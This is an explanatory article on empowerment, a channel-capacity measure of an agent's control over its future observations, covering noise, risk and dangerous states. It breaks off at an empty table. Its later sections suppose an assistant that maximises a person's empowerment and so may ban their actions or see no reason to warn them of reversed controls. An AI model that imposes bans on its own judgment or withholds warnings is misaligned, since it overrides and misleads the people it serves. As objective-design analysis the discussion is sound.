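# Empowerment as an Objective in Noisy and Risky Environments

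## What empowerment measures and how an agent uses it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how far an agent (an animal, a person, a robot, or a program in a simulated world) could control what it observes next in a given situation if it made the best possible use of its available actions. An agent has zero bits of empowerment if all its actions lead to the same observation, one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable observations, and two bits if it can reliably bring about any of four. The mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 to describe how much information a communication channel can carry. Researchers use empowerment as an objective for machines, so that a robot with no other instructions moves towards situations where its empowerment is high.

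### A utility without a task

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the idea in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a utility function, a rule for ranking situations, and then have to write and adjust another one for the next task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single utility that would suit any creature or machine and that an agent could work out from its immediate surroundings. They drew on the board game Othello, where good players value mobility, the number of moves open to them. In a companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, they gave other examples of things that provide more options, including the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Their motto was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

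The biological argument for empowerment is that evolution's feedback comes mostly through death and is therefore sparse, so an animal would benefit from a local signal of which situations are promising. This is still a hypothesis. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey co-written by one of the concept's originators, conceded that no work on the subject had yet made a conclusive argument for it. They also pointed out that if the state a machine's designer wants offers few options, an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there. Empowerment is therefore at best a sensible default for an agent that has no particular goal.

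Counting moves works in Othello but not in the world at large, where two different actions may have the same result and the result of a single action may vary. The companion paper of 2005 gave both difficulties as reasons for using information theory, which can handle them in one formula.

### From entropy to channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X is some quantity that nobody has observed yet, and p(x) is the probability that it takes the value x, then

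H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a fair four-sided die two bits, and a coin with two heads zero. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because guessing heads is nearly always right.

Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who has learned Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two. With A for the agent's action and S′ for what it observes afterwards,

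I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

The term H(S′) is the total variety of outcomes, and H(S′ | A) is the noise, the variety that remains when the agent's action is known.

Suppose a person presses one of two buttons, each half the time, and then either a red or a green lamp comes on. If each button lights its own lamp, the outcome has one bit of entropy. Knowing which button was pressed removes all of it, so the mutual information between button and lamp is one bit. If a hidden coin toss picks the lamp instead, the outcome still has one bit of entropy, and someone watching only the lamps could not tell the difference. But knowing which button was pressed now removes none of the entropy, so the mutual information is zero.

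Mutual information also depends on how often the agent uses each action. A person who always presses the left button conveys nothing, however good the wiring. Channel capacity is the mutual information at the best possible mix of actions, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actions to its later observations, starting from a given state s:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

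Because of the maximisation, empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's habits, only on the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) with which each action in state s leads to each outcome. Klyubin and colleagues noted that the maximisation also gives empowerment a causal interpretation, since mutual information is symmetric between the action A and the outcome S′, whereas capacity assumes a sender who is free to set A.

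A single action often makes little difference, so researchers usually score sequences of n actions by what the agent observes after the last one:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s).

Each sequence of actions counts as one large action. In this standard form, called open-loop empowerment, the agent chooses the whole sequence before it starts. Other versions let the agent choose later actions based on what happens along the way.

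### Counting outcomes on a grid

If nothing happens by chance, every action sequence has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left to maximise. Entropy is largest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by spreading its probability evenly over them. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach.

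The first example from 2005 was an agent on an infinite square grid that can step in four directions or stay put, and that senses its own position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Starting in the corner of a large board, where a step into the wall leaves it in place, the same agent can reach (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cells.

| Steps | Action sequences | Cells from the open centre | Empowerment (bits) | Cells from the corner | Empowerment (bits) |
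|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 | 21 | 4.39 |

Most of the 3,125 sequences are redundant and add nothing to the score. The logarithm also compresses differences. In five steps, an agent can reach nearly three times as many cells from the centre as from the corner, but the centre's score is only about one and a half bits higher.

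In a walled maze of ten by ten cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, so a local count reflected something about the whole maze. This is not guaranteed in general, because anything beyond the horizon of n steps cannot affect the score. A very long horizon does not solve the problem. Salge and colleagues observed that once the agent can get from any cell to any other in the time allowed, every cell scores the same and the measure gives no guidance. Someone therefore has to choose a sensible n, which makes empowerment a little less independent of the task than claimed.

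### Why the best mix of actions and not an even one

Empowerment is calculated by finding a maximum because the easier method, assuming that the agent uses all its actions equally often, can greatly understate the agent's choices. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent uses them equally often, it reaches the first state 99 times in 100, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). That is barely above the value of zero for a state in which all 100 actions do the same thing. The capacity is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which correctly reflects that the agent can choose between two distinct futures.

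The best mix gives half of the probability to the hundredth action and divides the rest among the other 99. The usual way to find such a mix is the 1972 Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities, measures how far each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome under the current mix, raises the probability of the actions that differ most, and repeats. One round is enough here because the hundredth action leads to an outcome that had a probability of 0.01. Its weight therefore grows a hundredfold while the others hardly change, which gives it half of the total after rescaling. Noisy channels generally need more rounds.

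A second example from Jung and colleagues has three states and two actions. In one state the two actions lead to different places, but many longer sequences from there end in a trap that the agent cannot leave. They report the results as an effective number of successor states. For a single action, the even mix and the capacity both give 2. For sequences of five actions, the even mix gives 1.14 because so many of the 32 sequences end in the trap, while the capacity is still 2 because the agent can reach two different states if it chooses well.

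One might object to that last condition. Capacity counts an option fully however few actions lead to it, and it assumes the agent knows which actions those are. A person locked in a room with 100 unlabelled buttons, one of which opens the door, has a full bit of empowerment but may well stay locked in. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes potential empowerment, which is the capacity, from effective empowerment, which is the information that one particular distribution of actions carries. The gap between them may be small for a robot with a good model of its own body, but it could be large for a person with habits and incomplete knowledge.

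### Imagined actions and real ones

Actions enter the procedure twice, and it is easy to confuse the two uses. To score a state, the agent works through the sequences that it could carry out from there, under the best mix, and carries out none of them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compared this to taking out the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. Then the agent has to do something. It takes each action that it could perform now, predicts the state that would follow, and performs the action whose successor has the highest score. Where an action could lead to several states, the agent can average their scores by probability and choose the action a that maximises

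Σ p(s′ | s, a) E(s′).

This average is the expected empowerment of the action. In *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation*, Papala, Polani and Tiomkin (2024) used the rule to set the speed of simulated cars.

The corner of the grid shows the difference between the imagined actions and the real ones. One-step empowerment is 1.58 bits in the corner, 2 bits in a cell along the wall and 2.32 bits in an interior cell. The imagined actions in the corner are spread evenly over the three reachable cells, and an agent that acted them out would just wander. The agent instead steps to a cell along the wall and then into the interior, where all cells have the same score.

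The 2008 paper applied the procedure to a standard problem in control engineering, a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The controller can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. It scores a state by considering all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and how precisely they would control the pole's final angle. It then chooses the push that leads to the higher-scoring state. The controller keeps the pole upright without being told to, because pushes can tip an upright pole either way but can't change the angle of a fallen one.

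However, a pole that leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scored up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one, but the controller could not get the system into those states during a continuous run. An empowered agent's actions depend on which states it can reach and hold, as well as on how they rank.

### What the agent can sense, and what it assumes

S′ in the formula stands for the agent's observation, which may leave out most of the world. Klyubin and colleagues showed how much this matters by adding a box to their open grid. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because paths that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent has the same effect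 on the world.

In an everyday example from the companion paper, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as one outcome if the agent observes only the page, but as two if it also feels its hands move. So whoever chooses the observed variables decides what counts as influence.

Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, name the two kinds of information that empowerment excludes. H(A | S′) covers unperceivable actions, such as pushing a box the robot cannot see. H(S′ | A) covers unactionable sensory information, which the agent receives but cannot affect, such as the position of a box that the robot sees but cannot move. The second example works only if the box's position is uncertain, because a box that always stays put adds no entropy. A box that somebody else pushes at random would be a clearer example.

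The agent also needs the probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which it has to get from a model, so its estimate of its own empowerment is only as good as that model. In the work of Papala and colleagues, each car computes its empowerment as if all the drivers around it followed the standard rules of the traffic simulation: speed up where possible, brake to avoid collisions, and sometimes brake for no reason. This is false for any neighbour that is also driven by empowerment. Traffic flow still improved in most settings, so a rough model can be good enough. However, an agent that overestimates its influence somewhere will still be drawn to that place.

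On the deterministic grid, having many possible outcomes was the same as having control over them. When chance is involved, an agent can have many possible outcomes without controlling which one occurs, as in the room where a coin toss picked the lamp. This raises the questions of whether randomness always lowers the empowerment score, how the averaging rule treats a gamble or a dangerous state, and whether practical estimates of empowerment can distinguish the effects of the agent's choices from chance.

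A machine's objective could also be to raise someone else's empowerment score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) formulates this for a robot that assists one human. The robot's behaviour becomes part of the channel between the human's actions and their outcomes. The best mix of human actions is used only to score the state, not to predict what the human will do. Such an assistant would seek whatever the formula rewards, including in how it treats chance, whether or not the person wanted it.

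## When noise lowers empowerment and when it does not

The effect of noise on empowerment follows from the formula for mutual information:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Randomness often raises both the variety of outcomes, H(S′), and the noise, H(S′ | A). Empowerment depends on the difference between them, so it stays the same if both rise by the same amount and falls only if the noise rises by more.

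Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A | S′), as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. H(A | S′) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for an observer who sees only the outcome. This form is often easier to reason with because it shows that noise lowers empowerment by making actions harder to tell apart by their outcomes.

The table gives the terms of the first formula, in bits and at the best mix of actions, for several small examples.

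| Situation | Variety of outcomes | Noise | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reliable actions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two actions whose results swap 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two actions whose results swap 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two actions, each leading to a random spot in its own room | 6.64 | 5.64 | 1 |
| 100 random outcomes and no influence | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |
| One sure action and one coin flip | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

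### Results that swap

In the earlier example with two buttons and two lamps, suppose each button lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time. Pressing each button equally often maximizes empowerment and makes both lamps equally likely, so the entropy of the outcome is one bit. When the button is known, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits. Empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits.

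An error rate of 10% lowers empowerment by nearly half because nobody watching the lamps can tell which presses went wrong, so every lamp leaves some doubt about what was pressed. If the faulty presses lit no lamp at all, empowerment would be 0.9 bits. The noise would still be 0.47 bits, but a dark panel would reveal the failure and add a third outcome, raising the variety to 1.37 bits.

Empowerment falls to 0.28 bits if the results swap 20% of the time and to zero at 50%, where the lamps no longer depend on the buttons. Above 50% it rises again, reaching a full bit when the buttons always light the wrong lamp, because a person who knows this can still choose either lamp.

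Errors also compound over time. If a result passes through two steps that each swap it 10% of the time, it ends up wrong 18% of the time and empowerment is 0.32 bits. After ten such steps, empowerment is less than 0.01 bits. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, found a related limit in a continuous-time linear system, where only the recent part of the control signal made a real difference to the final output, so empowerment stopped growing as the signal got longer.

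### Random landings in separate rooms

Now suppose an agent can go through either of two doors. Behind each door is a room with 50 spots, and the agent lands on one of them at random. If the agent chooses each door half the time, all 100 spots are equally likely, so the variety is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The noise is log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits, about twelve times as much as in the lamp example with 10% swaps. Yet empowerment is exactly one bit, the same as for two perfectly reliable actions, because each spot can be reached through only one of the doors.

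According to Jung and colleagues, empowerment reaches its maximum when no outcome can result from two different actions, however many outcomes each action has. If the rooms overlapped, so that ten of the 50 spots behind each door were in a shared hall, the agent would land in the hall 20% of the time and empowerment would be 0.8 bits. In their three-state example, one state has this kind of overlap, and its effective number of successors for a single action is 1.71 instead of 2.

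The randomness inside the rooms leaves empowerment unchanged only because the agent had just two actions to begin with. An agent that could walk to any of the 100 spots would have 6.64 bits of empowerment. If noise then left it able to choose the room but not the spot, it would lose 5.64 of those bits. The same noise can therefore have no effect on empowerment or remove most of it, depending on how precise the agent's control would otherwise be.

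### Variety without influence

If the agent cannot influence which of the 100 spots it lands on, the variety is still 6.64 bits, but the noise is now also 6.64 bits, so empowerment is zero. Reachability (how many outcomes are possible) is as high as it was with the two doors, but there is no longer any controllability (how reliably the choice of action determines the outcome).

This case separates empowerment from other objectives that researchers give to machines without a task. A machine that seeks novelty or surprise can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the next pattern of dots is always new. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes this "noisy TV" problem as a classic failure of systems that seek information, and presents empowerment as an alternative that favours the relations an agent can control. *Intrinsic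 Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in physical systems too, empowerment measures what intentional control can bring about and doesn't count the entropy of a state that merely drifts at random.

A noisy television still gives some empowerment to an agent that holds the remote control. Switching it on produces one of many random pictures, and switching it off produces a black screen. The agent can therefore choose between two distinguishable results, which gives it one bit of empowerment, as much as an ordinary light switch would.

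A state in which everything changes at random therefore has the same empowerment as one in which nothing changes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, connect this to the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, according to which people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or no effect. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people calculate anything like a channel capacity.

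### An action that works half the time

Noise and empowerment can also rise together. Suppose an agent has a single action, which always leads to room X, so its empowerment is zero. It then gains a second action, which is a coin flip between room X and a new room Y. If the agent uses the second action with probability q, it ends up in Y with probability q/2, and

I(A; S′) = h(q/2) − q,

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The second term is q because each use of the new action adds one bit of noise. The best choice is q = 0.4, which gives 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits, or exactly log₂ 1.25. The agent's situation has become less predictable and its score has gone up, because it now has some influence over whether it reaches Y.

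The gain shrinks as the chance of success falls, but it stays above zero. An action that reaches the new room 90% of the time gives 0.76 bits, compared with 0.05 bits at 10% and 0.005 bits at 1%.

More generally, adding an action can never lower capacity as long as the old actions work as before, because the best mix can leave the new action out. An even mix has to include it, so the even-mix value can fall. For example, if an agent has two reliable actions and gains a third that is a coin flip between the same two outcomes, capacity stays at one bit while the even-mix value drops to 0.67 bits.

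If chance alters an outcome after the action has had its effect, in a way that doesn't depend on which action was taken, it cannot increase the mutual information between action and outcome. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The mutual information may stay the same, as when the agent is shuffled around inside a room, or fall, as when the lamps swap. The coin flip raised the score only because it gave the agent access to a room it could not reach before.

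### Equal variance, unequal control

Many outcomes, such as the position of an arm or the speed of a car, are continuous quantities, for which variance is the familiar measure of spread. The law of total variance splits the spread in much the same way as the entropy formula splits variety:

Var(S′) = Var(E[S′ | A]) + E[Var(S′ | A)].

Outcome variance is the sum of two parts. The first is the signal, which is how much the average outcome varies as the agent changes its action. The second is the noise, which is how much the outcome still varies when the action is fixed.

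In the simplest continuous model, the Gaussian channel, the outcome is the agent's chosen signal plus noise from a bell curve that is the same for every action. A bell curve with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe v). Subtracting the entropy of the noise from that of the whole outcome cancels the constants and leaves

E = ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise).

The formula assumes a limit on the signal's variance, which Salge and colleagues compare to a limit on physical power. Without this limit, the agent could space its actions so far apart that no amount of noise would make one look like another. With the limit, the best distribution of actions is itself a bell curve.

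Two states with the same outcome variance can have very different empowerment. If both have a variance of 10, a state with a signal of 9 and noise of 1 has an empowerment of ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, while one with a signal of 1 and noise of 9 has only 0.08 bits. The outcomes follow the same bell curve in both states, so an easily computed proxy for empowerment, the variance of the final states reached by random actions, would rate them as equal. A third state with a variance of only 2 would have higher empowerment than either, at 2.16 bits, if 1.9 of that variance were signal.

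Outcomes with several dimensions, such as position and speed, work the same way. Tiomkin and colleagues split the total covariance matrix (which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together) into a part due to the controls and a part due to noise. Empowerment then depends on the ratio of the total matrix's determinant to the noise matrix's determinant.

### How much noise to assume

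If the noise in the Gaussian formula is zero, empowerment is infinite. Salge and colleagues explain that a real number with unlimited precision can store unlimited information, so an agent that could set and read one exactly would have infinitely many distinguishable options. No physical agent can do this, but a simulated one may come close, so researchers add noise to simulations that have none. Jung and colleagues add a small amount to deterministic control problems and interpret it as the limited resolution of the robot's actions or sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to keep the capacity finite.

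This makes the absolute score partly a convention. When the signal is strong, halving the standard deviation of the noise adds about one bit, even though the agent's abilities have not changed. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore requires researchers who compare different systems to report their noise model and hold it fixed.

An agent that uses empowerment to choose where to go needs only the ranking of states. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that the convention doesn't affect this ranking if every state has bell-curve noise of the same size, because H(S′ | A) is then the same constant everywhere and subtracting it can't change the order. This argument is a good approximation only when the noise is small compared with the agent's reach, because it ignores the spread that the noise adds to the first term.

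More noise can reverse the ranking of two states by empowerment. Suppose that in state X the agent controls one dimension of the outcome, with a signal variance of 10 per unit of power, and that in state Y it controls two dimensions, with a signal variance of 4 per unit of power in each. The agent has one unit of power in total. If the noise variance is 0.1 in every dimension, empowerment is 3.33 bits in X and 4.39 in Y. If the noise variance is 1, it is 1.73 bits in X and 1.58 in Y. Controlling a second dimension makes up for the weaker control in each only when noise is low.

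Salge and colleagues found such an inversion in a simulated pendulum. They varied the agent's power and kept the noise fixed, which has the same effect as varying the noise because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two. With low power, the pendulum swung up and balanced upright, as in most work on empowerment. With high power, a new ridge of high scores appeared around the lower resting position, and the controller could leave the pendulum hanging there. The noise level can therefore change behaviour, so a designer who adds noise for mathematical convenience should check whether the result depends on the amount.

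A little noise can also make the score more sensible. Without noise, two neighbouring grid cells count as two separate outcomes, just like two cells at opposite ends of the grid. Salge and colleagues note that when a method must pick a few action sequences to represent many, a little noise favours sequences that end far apart, because their results overlap less.

### Noise in the world, the actuators and the sensors

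Wind that pushes a drone off course is noise in the world. A motor that doesn't quite follow its commands is noise in the actuators, and a blurry camera is noise in the sensors. All three make the agent's actions harder to tell apart by their observed results. In the Gaussian model their contributions add up, so the empowerment score alone doesn't show which source lowered it, even though each source needs a different remedy.

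World noise often varies from place to place, and an agent that maximises empowerment will tend to avoid noisier places because it predicts that its actions would make less difference there, not because of the randomness itself. Salge and colleagues describe this in their 2014 paper as the effect of a localised noise source.

Moving to a place where its actions have more effect helps an agent overcome the world's noise but not its own actuator noise, because the motor errors are amplified along with the commands. Suppose that an agent's commands have a variance of 9, its motors add an error with a variance of 1, and the world adds noise with a variance of 1. The signal is then 9 and the total noise 2, which gives 1.23 bits of empowerment. If the agent moves to a place where its actions have ten times the effect, the variances of its commands and motor errors both grow a hundredfold. The signal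 becomes 900 and the noise 101, and empowerment rises to 1.65 bits. The world's noise now matters little, but the motor errors limit empowerment to 1.66 bits however sensitive the place is. To go further, the agent needs better motors or more skill. In a small simulated ring world, *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gave an agent increasing levels of a skill that made its moves slip less often, and median empowerment rose with each level.

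Empowerment can still distinguish more useful places from less useful ones when actuator noise is moderate. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, with a 20% chance that a move goes in a random direction. The scores ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. They were low in the corners, high in the centre, and higher around a spot where a passenger was waiting, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi another way to affect the world.

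Sensor noise is different because removing it raises empowerment without giving the agent any more effect on the world. If the signal is 9 and the noise is 1, with half the noise coming from the world and half from the camera, a perfect camera would raise empowerment from 1.66 to 2.12 bits. This matters to an engineer who wants a robot to have more physical influence, since a better camera may be the cheapest way to raise its empowerment.

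Poor sensing can also lower empowerment by leaving the agent unsure where it started. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions and reads its coordinates afterwards. If it knows where it started, each step leads to a different, predictable reading, and empowerment is two bits. If it has no idea where it started, the final reading gives it no information about which step it took, and empowerment is zero even though the steps are as reliable as before.

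### Noise that learning could remove

An agent computes its empowerment from a model, so gaps in its knowledge can lower the result just as noise does. Suppose the two buttons are perfectly reliable, but the agent doesn't know which one lights the red lamp. It considers both wirings equally likely, so it predicts a 50% chance of red for either button. Its computed empowerment is zero, the same as if a hidden coin toss picked the lamp. A single press would reveal the wiring and raise its computed empowerment to one bit, but with the coin toss it would stay at zero however many times the agent pressed.

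The same happens with partial knowledge. An agent that is 90% sure of the wiring computes an empowerment of 0.53 bits, as it would for buttons that misfire 10% of the time. The formula uses only the probability of each outcome given each action, which is the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the agent would have to keep both candidate wirings in its model and compute empowerment separately for each. Each would give one bit, and the gap between that and 0.53 bits would indicate that the agent had something to learn.

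An agent that maximises computed empowerment may stay away from a region it has never explored, because its predictions there are vague. Salge and colleagues point out that exploring the region and updating the model could increase the agent's empowerment in the long run. In their 2013 survey, they had already listed distinguishing truly random states from poorly modelled ones as a problem for future research. They suggested that an agent that predicted how learning would change its own model might explore to increase its empowerment. The 2014 paper still described the theory as being at its beginning.

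### Good and bad outcomes

In all of these examples, empowerment depends on how well the results distinguish the actions, not on how much the results vary or what they are worth. In the coin-flip example, the second action would add 0.32 bits whether the new room contained a meal or a hole in the floor. Yiu and colleagues describe this indifference to reward as an advantage, since an agent that learns to control things regardless of reward may later find the skill useful for a new goal.

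Empowerment doesn't depend on which action leads to which outcome, and this can be a serious defect for someone who already has a goal. Suppose a lift is rewired so that every button leads to the wrong floor. The channel capacity from buttons to floors hasn't changed, but a passenger who presses the button for the floor they want will end up on a different one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a related quantity, the mutual information between a person's goal and the events that follow. Relabelling the outcomes leaves this information unchanged, while the chance of attaining any goal drops to zero. The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed, whereas a real passenger might work out the new wiring after a few rides.

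They also show that empowerment can be higher for an interface that gives a person a lot of influence over things irrelevant to all of their possible goals than for one that lets them attain every one of those goals. This problem doesn't go away with practice. In randomly generated environments, empowerment was correlated with two measures that do take account of goals, but agreed with them on the best state only about half the time.

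Harm can lower an agent's empowerment only by reducing what the agent can control, as when a fall breaks a robot's legs or kills an animal.

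## How empowerment ranks gambles and dangerous states

When an agent can't be sure which state a move will lead to, it usually scores the move by its expected empowerment, the probability-weighted average over the possible states. This treats empowerment as a utility, so empowerment also determines how much risk the agent will accept, including the risk of death.

### Averaging bits

Suppose an agent can go through one of two doors. The first leads to a room with four reliable options, where its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The second leads with equal probability to a room with 16 options (4 bits) or a room with one (0 bits). The expected empowerment of the second door is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 bits, so the agent is indifferent between the two. An agent that maximized the average number of options would choose the second door, which leads to 8.5 on average.

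The logarithm makes the agent risk-averse about how many options it has. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from one option to two is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the same logarithmic curve for the utility of money in 1738.

Whether the agent seems cautious depends on whether gains are measured in options or in coins. Suppose each coin buys control of one independent two-way switch. Ten coins then give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options, or ten bits, and 20 coins give 20 bits. An equal chance of 20 coins or none also averages ten bits, so the agent is indifferent between that gamble and ten coins for sure. It is therefore averse to risk in options but not in coins.

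Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, warn in a footnote that empowerment is strictly only a "pseudo-utility" because it is not certainty-equivalent. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure prospect that is exactly as good as the gamble, like the four options above. Standard decision theory constructs utilities from preferences between gambles, which justifies averaging them. Empowerment comes from channel capacity instead, so averaging its values in bits is an extra assumption.

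The score can also depend on when the agent computes it. For the two buttons whose wiring is unknown, empowerment averaged over the two possible wirings is one bit, but a person who has to press before learning the wiring has zero empowerment.

According to the same footnote, researchers nearly always use empowerment as a utility anyway, without noticeable harm. That is useful evidence, but the usual test problems, such as balancing a pole or moving around a grid, seldom offer an agent far more options in exchange for a substantial chance of death.

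### Why death scores zero

In a dead state, every action leads to the same observation, so empowerment is zero. This is the lowest possible score, but it is finite because a dead agent still has one possible outcome, which is to stay dead, and log₂ 1 = 0. Having no possible outcomes would give a score of minus infinity.

The difference matters a great deal. A gambler whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth refuses any bet that could leave them with nothing, whatever the prize. An agent that maximises expected empowerment will risk death if the prize is large enough. If it has m options now, it will accept a probability p of death in return for N options whenever

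(1 − p) log₂ N > log₂ m.

An agent with four options now would accept any risk of death below 80% for the prospect of 1,024 options. The logarithm limits such gambles, since a 99% risk would require the prospect of more than 2²⁰⁰ options. But 201 independent on-off switches provide that many, so the agent could still take that risk in a rich enough environment.

A score of zero can also mean either death or temporary helplessness. A passenger strapped into a fairground ride can't affect where they will be in ten seconds, so if only position counts, their ten-second empowerment is zero too. The two cases get different scores only if the horizon extends past the end of the ride.

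### Danger at every step

Suppose now that the danger is in the place itself. The agent has n actions, each with its own outcome, but every action also kills it with probability q. If it uses the actions equally often, the terms of the mutual information are

H(S′) = h(q) + (1 − q) log₂ n and H(S′ | A) = h(q),

where h(q) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The difference is the capacity:

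E = (1 − q) log₂ n.

This is the same kind of channel as the button that sometimes lights no lamp. With eight options and a 25% chance of death, empowerment is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 bits. A safe place with four options has 2 bits, so the agent would choose the place where it is likely to die within a few steps. It would prefer the dangerous place for any chance of death q below one third.

The reason is that one-step empowerment ignores everything the agent loses later by dying. Suppose instead that it maximises the sum of its empowerment over all future steps, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The safe place is then worth

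2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ).

In the dangerous place the agent survives each step with probability 0.75, so the total is 2.25/(1 − 0.75γ). The two places have equal totals at γ = 1/3, and above that the safe place has the higher total. At γ = 0.9 the total is 20 bits in the safe place and 6.9 bits in the dangerous one.

A longer horizon can have a similar effect without any discounting. If the number of distinct outcomes multiplies with each step, the dangerous place has a two-step capacity of 0.75² × 6 = 3.38 bits and the safe one has 4 bits. But the standard agent that Tiomkin, Salge and Polani describe is greedy and doesn't add up scores over time, so a designer who wants the protection of the discounted sum has to build it in.

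When the danger is smaller, an agent must be more patient to avoid it. If the chance of death is 1% per step, the place with eight options is worth 2.97 bits per step, and the agent prefers the safe place only if its discount factor γ exceeds 0.98. An agent with a γ of 0.95 would choose the dangerous place, even though it would die there after about 100 steps on average.

Making the agent more patient doesn't make it more cautious about a single large risk. Suppose it can cross a dangerous road once and then have eight safe options forever instead of four. Crossing is worth (1 − p) × 3/(1 − γ), where p is the risk of death, and staying is worth 2/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ cancels, so the agent crosses whenever p is below one third. Most people would call it reckless to accept a risk near that limit to go from four options to eight.

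### Railings and bans

These calculations matter more when an assistant maximises someone else's empowerment, because the assistant may then decide which dangers that person faces.

Suppose a person on a platform can walk to any of four spots, but slips over the edge with probability q on each step. Their empowerment is 2(1 − q) bits. A railing would raise it to 2 bits, so in this case maximizing empowerment favors the obvious choice of adding one.

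But the person may also be able to step off the edge on purpose. Death is then an outcome they can choose, and one-step capacity counts it like any other. With this fifth action, empowerment without the railing is

log₂(1 + 4 × 2^(−h(q)/(1 − q))).

If the person slips 10% of the time, the score without the railing is 1.92 bits, and adding the railing still raises it. If they slip 1% of the time, the score without the railing is 2.26 bits, and adding the railing lowers it. The railing makes no difference to the score at a slip rate of about 7.5%, which is far higher than anyone would accept on a real platform.

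The figure of 2.26 bits comes from the best mix of actions, in which the person steps off the edge about one time in five. These actions are only imagined, so an assistant that adds up empowerment over time must separately predict what the person will do. If the person never steps off deliberately but slips 1% of the time, the railing is worthwhile when γ is above 0.93.

Unlike a railing, a ban removes an action without changing the others. It cannot raise one-step capacity, because having an extra action never lowers it. Suppose a person has four safe actions and can also climb a cliff, which leads either to the summit or to death. No other action leads to either outcome, so anyone who sees the outcome knows whether the person climbed. The capacity is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits whether the climb kills one climber in 100 or 99 in 100. Banning the climb reduces it to 2 bits.

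A ban on climbing may still raise total empowerment over time. A person who climbs on one time step in five, with a 10% chance of dying each time, faces a 2% risk of death per step, so an assistant with a discount factor above 0.89 would ban climbing. But the decision depends almost entirely on how the assistant expects the person to behave. If it assumes that the person always acts to preserve their own long-run empowerment, it predicts no climbing at all, and the ban lowers empowerment by 0.32 bits per step for no benefit.

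### Warnings

Suppose a machine has two controls that are reversed half the time. If the person can't tell when, their empowerment is zero, as with the unknown wiring. If the assistant tells them before each use whether the controls are reversed, their empowerment is one bit. The warning adds as much empowerment as a perfectly reliable new switch. More generally, such information can't lower a person's empowerment, because they can always ignore it.

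This holds only if the assistant computes empowerment from what the person knows. The assistant knows whether the controls are currently in reverse. If it includes that fact in the state s in E(s), it finds one bit of empowerment with or without the warning, so it has no reason to give the warning.

An example with a panel of ten buttons combines these interventions. Nine buttons have different useful effects, and one kills whoever presses it. The person knows what each button would do if it were safe, but not which one is deadly.

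| What the assistant does | One-step empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
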